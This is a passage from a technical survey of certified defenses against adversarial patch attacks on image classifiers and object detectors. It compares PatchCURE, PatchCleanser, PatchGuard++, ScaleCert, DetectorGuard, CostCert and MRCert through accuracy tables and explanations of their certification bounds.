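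PatchCURE lets the defender trade the three measures against each other, but no version scores high on all three. Its fastest versions are about 14 points or more below PatchCleanser in certified accuracy, and its most robust version is as slow as PatchCleanser. A larger transformer can also raise accuracy, but it uses more memory. ViT-L with all 24 layers narrow reached about the same accuracy and speed as ViT-B with nine of its twelve layers narrow, but used 1,203 megabytes instead of 516.

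As the patch grows, full-height strips lose certified accuracy fastest, while the 2×2 groups lose less. Xiang and colleagues recommend the smallest receptive field that still gives acceptable clean accuracy. The defender has to estimate the patch's size and shape before choosing the masks, a limitation PatchCURE inherits from double-masking.

### The old BagNet with new training

PatchCURE's experiments show that much of the clean accuracy lost with small receptive fields in 2020 was due to the training rather than the narrow view itself. Xiang's group trained BagNet-17 from scratch with a more recent ResNet recipe. Without a defense, it reached 67.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.5% in the PatchGuard experiments. ResNet-50 improved less, from 76.1% to 80.1%, so the gap between the two networks shrank from 19.6 to 12.8 points.

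With double-masking on its final feature map, the retrained BagNet-17 had 65.4% clean accuracy and 44.1% certified accuracy, which are 10.8 and 18.1 points higher than PatchGuard's results with the same type of network. Better training explains the whole gain on clean images, because both defenses lower BagNet-17's clean accuracy by 1.9 points. The certified gain probably comes from both the training and the new aggregation rule.

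Wider receptive fields helped the BagNets less than they helped the transformers. BagNet-45, with a 45-pixel field, reached 72.4% clean accuracy under PatchCURE but only 34.9% certified accuracy. The 14×1 transformer did better on both measures and ran faster. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer's tolerance for missing input.

### Detecting an attack and recovering the label

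Some papers report higher certified accuracies for the weaker guarantee of *Minority Reports Defense*, which allows the defense to raise an alarm instead of giving the correct label. A person or another system must then classify the image, and an attacker can trigger the alarm at will.

PatchCURE can certify detection if the defender replaces double-masking with the Minority Reports rule, which returns a label only if the predictions under all masks agree. With twelve narrow layers and 14×2 groups, PatchCURE then certifies detection against a 2% patch for 64.7% of ImageNet images, compared with 44.2% for label recovery. ViP's detection mode reaches 74.6%, and the Minority Reports rule applied to an ordinary ViT reaches 74.3%.

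Clean and certified accuracy are equal for these three defenses because both require every masked prediction on the clean image to give the right label. When this condition holds, an attack can't succeed unnoticed, because one of the masks will hide the patch and restore the right label. The defense then either outputs that label, if all the predictions agree, or raises an alarm. Because the defenses also raise false alarms on unpatched images, their clean accuracy is much lower than the 83.7% of the undefended ViT-B.

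Detection has remained a separate line of research from recovery. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) evaluates detection defenses on ImageNet with the same 2% patch that the recovery papers use, so the detection and recovery figures are easy to confuse.

### The standing of the approach in 2025 and 2026

The highest certified accuracy reported for ImageNet with a 2% patch is 75.5%, from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), with 84.5% clean accuracy. They present the result as label recovery. CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that several masks (six in the main experiments) cover each possible patch position. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defense returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

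The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch the required number of times, but not that the rule returns the right label. Suppose there are 20 masks, and the six that hide the patch yield the true label, "dog". If the attacker makes 13 of the other 14 predictions "toaster" and one "dog", then "dog" appears seven times and "toaster" 13 times. Because no class appears exactly six times, the defense returns "toaster". An actual patch may not be able to control the predictions so precisely, but a certificate has to rule out the possibility.

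CertMask's 75.5% is also very close to the detection results for transformers. It may therefore measure how often all the single-mask predictions are correct, which is enough to guarantee detection but not recovery. The figure does not belong in a ranking of certified label recovery until someone proves that CertMask's voting rule guarantees the correct label.

Excluding CertMask, the best certified accuracy is 64.9%, with 82.4% clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues quote these figures for Greedy Cutout, a method Saha, Yu and colleagues published in 2023 for training the classifier inside PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser's original result has slightly higher clean accuracy.

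| ImageNet, 2% patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 82.4% | 64.9% | right label |
| PatchCleanser, original figures | 83.9% | 62.1% | right label |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | right label |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | right label |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | right label |
| ViP, detection mode | 74.6% | 74.6% | right label or alarm |
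| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | right label claimed, not proven |

Recent work mostly builds on masking. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certified defenses to images with several labels, divides the field into small-receptive-field and masking defenses and calls PatchCleanser the current state of the art. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows that masking depends heavily on the classifier. For a 2.4% patch on traffic-sign images, PatchCleanser certified 4.8% of images with a normally trained ResNet-50 and 60.0% after the network was trained with masks. This training lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The test covered 2,000 images, and each image needed 666 passes through the network.

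In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues treat PatchCURE as the leading masking defense and obtain 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy with the PatchCURE setting they chose. Their own defense can also certify an image that may already contain a patch, which PatchCURE cannot do once the patch changes the underlying network's prediction. This stronger guarantee lowers ordinary certified accuracy to 39.5%. They build their defense on PatchCURE's transformer with local attention, so it also uses a small receptive field.

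For ordinary label recovery, pure small-field models now serve mainly as baselines. *CertMask* compares its defense with Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard but uses no part of either, and Zhou's group reports that PatchCURE with BagNet could not certify any image against two patches. The main exception is speed. PatchCURE with all twelve layers narrow is essentially a small-field model with a better aggregation rule, and it processes 190 images per second, far more than any wide-view defense in its comparison. Certificates for ranked predictions also still use voting on partial views, although *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* acknowledges that masking has overtaken voting when only the top label counts.

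## 2021 to 2026: other guarantees built on the same bound

Most of the certificates described so far guarantee that the defense returns the right label for an image with one patch. The limit on how many features a patch can affect also supports other guarantees. A defender can use it to raise an alarm instead of guaranteeing the right label, protect a system that locates several objects, allow for more than one patch, or check whether to trust a new image from a camera.

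### An alarm instead of a label

PatchGuard++, which Xiang and Mittal presented in 2021, applies the idea behind *Minority Reports Defense* to a network with small receptive fields. Instead of running the whole network again for each mask, it runs BagNet-33 once and moves the mask over the feature map:

1. Classify the image from the complete feature map.
2. Place a mask the size of the window that a patch can affect at every position in turn, and classify the image from the remaining features.
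3. Ignore every masked prediction whose confidence is below a threshold τ.
4. Raise an alarm if any other masked prediction differs from the unmasked one. Otherwise return the unmasked prediction.

For a 32-pixel patch, the mask covers 8 by 8 features and has 289 possible positions on BagNet-33's 24 by 24 map. Each position requires only averaging the features again and applying a linear classifier. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that *Minority Reports Defense* needs 36,481 passes through the network for the same patch, or about 49 seconds per ImageNet image.

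The defender certifies a test image if every masked prediction on the clean image is correct with confidence above τ. As in *Minority Reports Defense*, one of the masks then hides everything that a patch can change and restores the correct label. A patch that makes the unmasked prediction wrong therefore always triggers an alarm.

Attack detection is easier to prove than label recovery because the defender needs only one reliable masked prediction and doesn't have to know which one it is. Suppose 288 masked predictions are "toaster" and one is "dog". The picture may show a dog and a patch, or it may show a toaster hidden by the mask that produced "dog". An alarm is acceptable in both cases, but a defense that names the object must tell them apart.

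The six-position example used earlier to explain robust masking shows the difference. The true class leads the wrong class by 3, 1, 5, 1, 3 and 2 at the six positions. Masking any two neighbouring positions leaves a total lead of at least 9, so the certificate for an alarm holds comfortably. The certificate for the right label had a margin of only 2, because it has to allow for both the patch and a mask that removes good evidence elsewhere.

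The results below are for a patch covering 2% of the image on ImageNette and ImageNet, and 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. For PatchGuard++, certified accuracy counts either a correct label or an alarm as a success.

| | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17, right label | 95.0% / 86.7% | 54.6% / 26.0% | 83.9% / 47.3% |
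| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 96.9% / 87.7% | 62.9% / 28.0% | 84.8% / 68.9% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 95.3% / 92.9% | 60.9% / 39.0% | 78.0% / 76.3% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.3 | – | 56.1% / 45.4% | – |

Lowering τ makes the defense ignore fewer masked predictions, so it certifies more images but also raises more false alarms on unpatched images. Xiang and Mittal do not report the false-alarm rate separately, but it can be roughly estimated because their clean accuracy counts these alarms as errors. In the PatchGuard experiments, BagNet-33 without a defense correctly classified 97.2% of ImageNette images and 91.3% of CIFAR-10 images. If the network in PatchGuard++ is equally accurate, at τ = 0.5 the defense raises false alarms on about 2% of ImageNette images and 13% of CIFAR-10 images that the network would have classified correctly.

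### Masks guided by the first layer

Han and colleagues keep an ordinary ResNet-50 and use only the small receptive fields of its early layers. They argue that a small patch can change the final label only by producing very strong activations early in the network. In their tests, the 200 strongest positions in the first layer formed a single cluster in about 75% of patched images, while most unpatched images had several clusters.

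ScaleCert keeps only the 10 to 20% of first-layer positions with the highest activation. It traces these back to their input pixels and slides a mask over the parts of the image where it would overlap those pixels. The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so nine neighbouring mask positions hide the patch completely. The defense raises an alarm if the predictions for such a block of nine are all the same label and that label differs from the unmasked prediction, or if most masked predictions differ from the unmasked one.

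An image gets a certificate if the network classifies it correctly under each of these masks. The defender can skip all other mask positions, because a mask there covers only pixels that the network already ignores. After merging masks that overlap heavily, Han's group needed 25 to 64 passes and 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per image.

The following figures from their comparison show clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet. The results for the largest patch come from the appendix of *ScaleCert*.

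| Patch size | 1% | 2% | 3% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ | 61.8% / 36.3% | 61.6% / 33.9% | 61.5% / 31.1% | 61.5% / 22.2% |
| ScaleCert | 62.8% / 60.4% | 58.5% / 55.4% | 56.4% / 52.8% | 50.6% / 42.7% |

ScaleCert certifies far more images. Its ResNet-50 is also much more accurate than BagNet, but false alarms cancel this advantage, so its clean accuracy is no better overall. In a test with 15% of the first-layer positions and a 2% patch, the pruned network classified 74.6% of images correctly, but clean accuracy with the alarm was 58.7%. ScaleCert either returns the network's label or raises an alarm, so the difference should be false alarms on about one in five of the images that the network classified correctly.

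An alarm also indicates where the patch probably is. Han's group attacked 10,000 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, using patches that covered 5% of the pixels. Accuracy fell to 14.0%. Covering the suspected area raised it to 85.8%, but this step has no proven guarantee.

### Objects that a patch has hidden

An object detector returns a list of labeled boxes instead of one label for the whole picture. In a hiding attack, a patch makes the detector miss an object, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. Researchers have hidden people from detectors with printed T-shirts, and a patch can also hide an object that is some distance away from it.

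*DetectorGuard* leaves the ordinary detector as it is and adds a BagNet that looks for objects the detector has missed:

1. The ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, lists its boxes.
2. BagNet-33 computes local logits for the whole image, and the defense sets negative logits to zero.
3. The defense slides an 8 by 8 window over the feature map, adds up the logits in it for each class, and credits the sums to every position in the window.
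4. It marks a position as occupied if the highest total for any class other than "background" exceeds a threshold.
5. It erases the marks inside the detector's boxes. If a dense cluster of marks remains, it raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the boxes.

Clipped BagNet limits the scores from above and below, but DetectorGuard needs only the lower limit. An attacker who wants to hide an object has to reduce its scores but can't push them below zero. Raising the scores would only create more marks and make an alarm more likely.

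The certificate applies to one object at a time. For every patch position, the defender sets all the logits that the patch can affect to zero and rebuilds the map of marks. If a cluster always remains inside the object's true box, no patch can hide the object completely, because the defense raises an alarm unless the ordinary detector reports a box that accounts for the marks. The proof holds however the ordinary detector behaves under attack.

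The defense only slightly reduces performance on unpatched images. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, YOLOv4's average precision fell from 92.9% to 92.4%. Average precision is a standard measure that combines missed and false boxes. The defense raised a false alarm on 4.0% of images, with the detector set to find 80% of the objects. Clean performance remains high because the defense uses the ordinary detector's output when BagNet misses an object, so the miss causes no error. False alarms occur mainly when BagNet mistakes background for an object, so the defense uses a high threshold. They can also occur when BagNet finds a real object that the ordinary detector has missed. With a hypothetical detector that misses nothing on unpatched images, the false-alarm rate was only 0.9%.

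The high threshold makes the guarantee harder to obtain. The next table shows the share of objects certified against a 32-pixel patch, which covers about 0.6% of the image. COCO has 80 object classes, and KITTI contains street scenes photographed from a car.

| Certified objects, with YOLOv4 | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
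| COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

Many objects are too small for a strong guarantee. About 45% of the objects in COCO and KITTI are smaller than the patch, so it can cover them completely. Large objects are certified more often, and about 60% of the dogs in PASCAL VOC have a certificate against a nearby patch. But the pedestrian with a printed T-shirt falls under the last column, where the guarantee rarely applies.

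Even for a certified object, the proof does not cover the label or the exact outline. An attacker may get the detector to report a pedestrian as a car or to draw a box around only one leg. *DetectorGuard* argues that a self-driving car would still stop in such cases. The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. The paper suggests checking each box with a second robust classifier, but only as an empirical defense.

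### More than one patch

For sums of bounded scores, extra patches add to the number of affected features. Against m patches, the total test for votes requires a lead of more than 2mk. In BagCert with a 7-pixel field, a 5 by 5 patch affects at most 121 of 1,024 positions, so two patches require a lead of more than 484 votes and four require more than 968. Five would require more than 1,210, which is impossible with only 1,024 votes. For column smoothing on CIFAR-10, the required lead is already impossible with two patches.

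With several patches, the defender would have to check every combination of windows, because the window test depends on where the votes lie. A faster check is to find the window where a single patch would reduce the lead most and multiply that reduction by the number of patches. This is safe because overlapping patches never reduce the lead by more than the sum of their separate reductions. In the earlier row of eleven votes, the right class leads by 5, and a patch on the worst window reduces that lead by 4. One patch therefore leaves a lead of at least 1, but two can reverse the result.

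Robust masking does not extend in this way because it deletes only one window per class. If an attacker controls the first two and last two positions in the earlier row of six and sets the wrong class's evidence to 100 at both ends, the defense deletes one of these values and keeps the other. The true class has at most 21 on the clean image, so the wrong class wins. PatchGuard's lemma does not apply here because it assumes that all the attacker's evidence fits inside one window the size of the mask.

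Deleting two windows would restore the limit on the wrong class, but the true class could then lose two windows to the patches and two more to the masks, which would leave nothing in this short row. Clipping the scores avoids this problem, which is one reason *DetectorGuard* uses clipping in its main tests and says robust masking has only limited robustness to several patches.

The number of combinations also makes evaluation computationally demanding. A 32-pixel patch has about 148,000 possible positions in a 416 by 416 image, and two patches have more than 10 billion combinations. Working on the feature map reduces these to 1.4 million. *DetectorGuard* therefore reports a small test with 50 images, a hypothetical perfect detector and one sixteenth of the combinations. Adding a second 32-pixel patch lowered the share of objects that passed from 22.4% to 18.0% for patches close to the object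 and from 8.7% to 3.1% for patches on it. For distant patches, the share stayed at 27.3%. The true shares may be lower, because a full certificate would also have to cover the untested combinations.

Defenses that mask the image or its features and compare predictions need more masks as the number of patches grows. Zhou and colleagues explain that a defense against two patches must apply two masks at a time to detect an attack and four at a time to recover the label. In their tests, neither PatchCURE nor the voting defense could certify any ImageNet-sized image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger.

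### Staying among the top few labels

Some applications, such as a shopping app that suggests products for a photograph, show the user several labels. In PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues guarantee that the true class is among the top few labels by counting, for each patch position, how many wrong classes could match or exceed its score.

This test is too pessimistic when each position has a single vote, because it counts the same affected votes toward every rival class. A 32-pixel patch can affect 50 votes from strips 19 pixels wide, so the test allows for almost 50,000 extra votes across the 999 wrong classes of ImageNet.

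CostCert, the method in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, uses a single budget for all rivals. It repeats these steps for every patch position:

1. Remove every vote that the patch can affect and count the rest for each class.
2. Count the rivals that already have at least as many votes as the true class.
3. Work out how many more rivals would have to draw level to push the true class out of the top k, where k now stands for the length of the list.
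4. Choose the strongest of the remaining rivals and add up the votes they lack.

If, at every position, this sum exceeds the number of votes the attacker controls, the true class stays in the top k. The attacker needs the fewest votes to succeed when it chooses the strongest rivals, so there is no need to check other ways of dividing the votes.

Suppose the true class has 30 untouched votes, its rivals have 28, 26, 25, 24, 22 and 20, and the attacker controls 12 more. Any one rival could reach 30 if it received all 12, so the older test guarantees only a place in the top seven. Raising the first three rivals to 30 takes 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 of the attacker's votes. Raising the fourth as well would take 17, more than the attacker has, so the true class is guaranteed to stay in the top four.

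The saving depends on each position having only one vote. In BagCert, a position can vote for several classes, so an attacker could use one corrupted position to add votes for every rival class at once, and a common budget would no longer be valid.

The older test's weakness is clearest with large patches. A patch 96 pixels wide covers 18% of an ImageNet picture and can affect 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of 224 strips. The true class then has at most 110 untouched votes, so even a class with no votes could overtake it. The older test therefore counts all 999 rivals as threats and guarantees only a place in the top 1,000, which every class has. But the attacker would need 220 votes to lift two rivals with no votes to 110 each, and controls only 114, so CostCert can still certify a place in the top two.

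The experiments match this calculation. With a 96-pixel patch, PatchGuard's certified accuracy fell to zero, while CostCert retained up to 57.3%. The 57.3% is presumably for a list of two or more labels, since no image could be certified for first place under these conditions.

### Certifying the image that arrives

Researchers usually calculate certified accuracy on clean test images with known labels. A deployed system receives an unlabeled image that may already contain a patch, and its operator wants to know whether to trust the answer.

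A certificate for the right label can help here because the threat model is symmetric. If an attacker turns the original image x into x′ by repainting one region, restoring that region's old content turns x′ back into x, so each image is an allowed patched version of the other. If the received image x′ passes the certification test, the defense returns the same label for every image that differs from x′ only inside one allowed region. These images include x, so the patch has not changed the label. Zhou and colleagues credit this argument to Yatsura and colleagues (2023).

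The test checks whether the predicted label is stable, so the defender can run it without the true label. It can't show that the predicted label is correct. If the defense misclassifies the original image, the test may still certify the wrong label.

An alarm certificate is much less useful for this purpose, because if it passes on the received image, it shows only that the original would have produced the same label or an alarm.

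Certifying an attacked image is harder than certifying a clean one. The first patch may already have reduced the lead by 2k votes, and the total test still requires a remaining lead of more than 2k in case there is a second patch. The clean image therefore needs a lead of more than 4k to guarantee that every attacked version passes, which is also the lead needed for a certificate against two patches.

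Masking defenses such as PatchCURE certify a label only if every prediction with two masks matches the unmasked prediction. If a patch has changed the unmasked prediction from "dog" to "toaster" and a mask over the patch restores "dog", the predictions don't match. PatchCURE may still return "dog", but it can't certify that label.

Zhou and colleagues' MRCert (2026) belongs to this masking family. It first tests whether the image looks unpatched by checking that no pair of masks changes the prediction. If a pair does, it searches for a single mask under which adding any two more masks leaves the prediction unchanged, and returns the label predicted under that mask. To certify this label, it checks that adding any three more masks also leaves the prediction unchanged.

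Zhou's group tested both defenses on 500 images per dataset to which they had applied a real attack. The ImageNet results were as follows.

| | 16-pixel patch, PatchCURE | 16-pixel patch, MRCert | 32-pixel patch, PatchCURE | 32-pixel patch, MRCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label returned | 67.6% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Right label with a certificate | 12.8% | 44.2% | 0% | 24.8% |
| Same, among images that fooled the undefended network | 0% | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% |

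PatchCURE recovered more labels, but the user could not tell which of its answers to trust. MRCert issued a certificate with about half of its correct answers under the larger patch.

These figures describe one attack. To cover every attack, Zhou and colleagues also counted the clean images for which every patched version would get the right label and a certificate. This requires the right prediction under every combination of four masks. MRCert met this standard on 38.7% of images for a 16-pixel patch and 15.6% for a 32-pixel patch, compared with 30.5% and 12.1% for a voting defense. Its clean accuracy was about 10 points higher, at 81.3%. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

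### Attacks outside the bound

All these guarantees assume a maximum patch size, and a patch of the right area but an unexpected shape can also break them. The effect of exceeding the limit depends on the aggregation rule. In PatchGuard, a slightly larger patch can leave a corrupted feature outside the mask, and that feature's score has no upper limit. In a voting scheme, each additional corrupted vote lowers the lead by at most 2. With BagNet-17's window sizes, a lead of 100 votes exceeds the 72 required for a 32-pixel patch and is enough for every patch up to 40 pixels wide, which can affect up to 49 votes. A 41-pixel patch can affect 64 votes, so the total test fails.

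The bound gives no guarantee against small changes spread over the whole image, because they reach every receptive field. With BagNet-17, k would be 676 of 676, and no lead could be large enough. Levine and Feizi tested such an attack, and their defended model did somewhat worse than an undefended one, which suggests that small receptive fields give no incidental protection either.

Real stickers can cause a milder form of the same problem. A sticker may cast a shadow or change the camera's exposure, which alters pixels outside the patch region assumed in the proof. A defender can account for a shadow at the sticker's edge by assuming a slightly larger patch, but a change in exposure affects the whole image.
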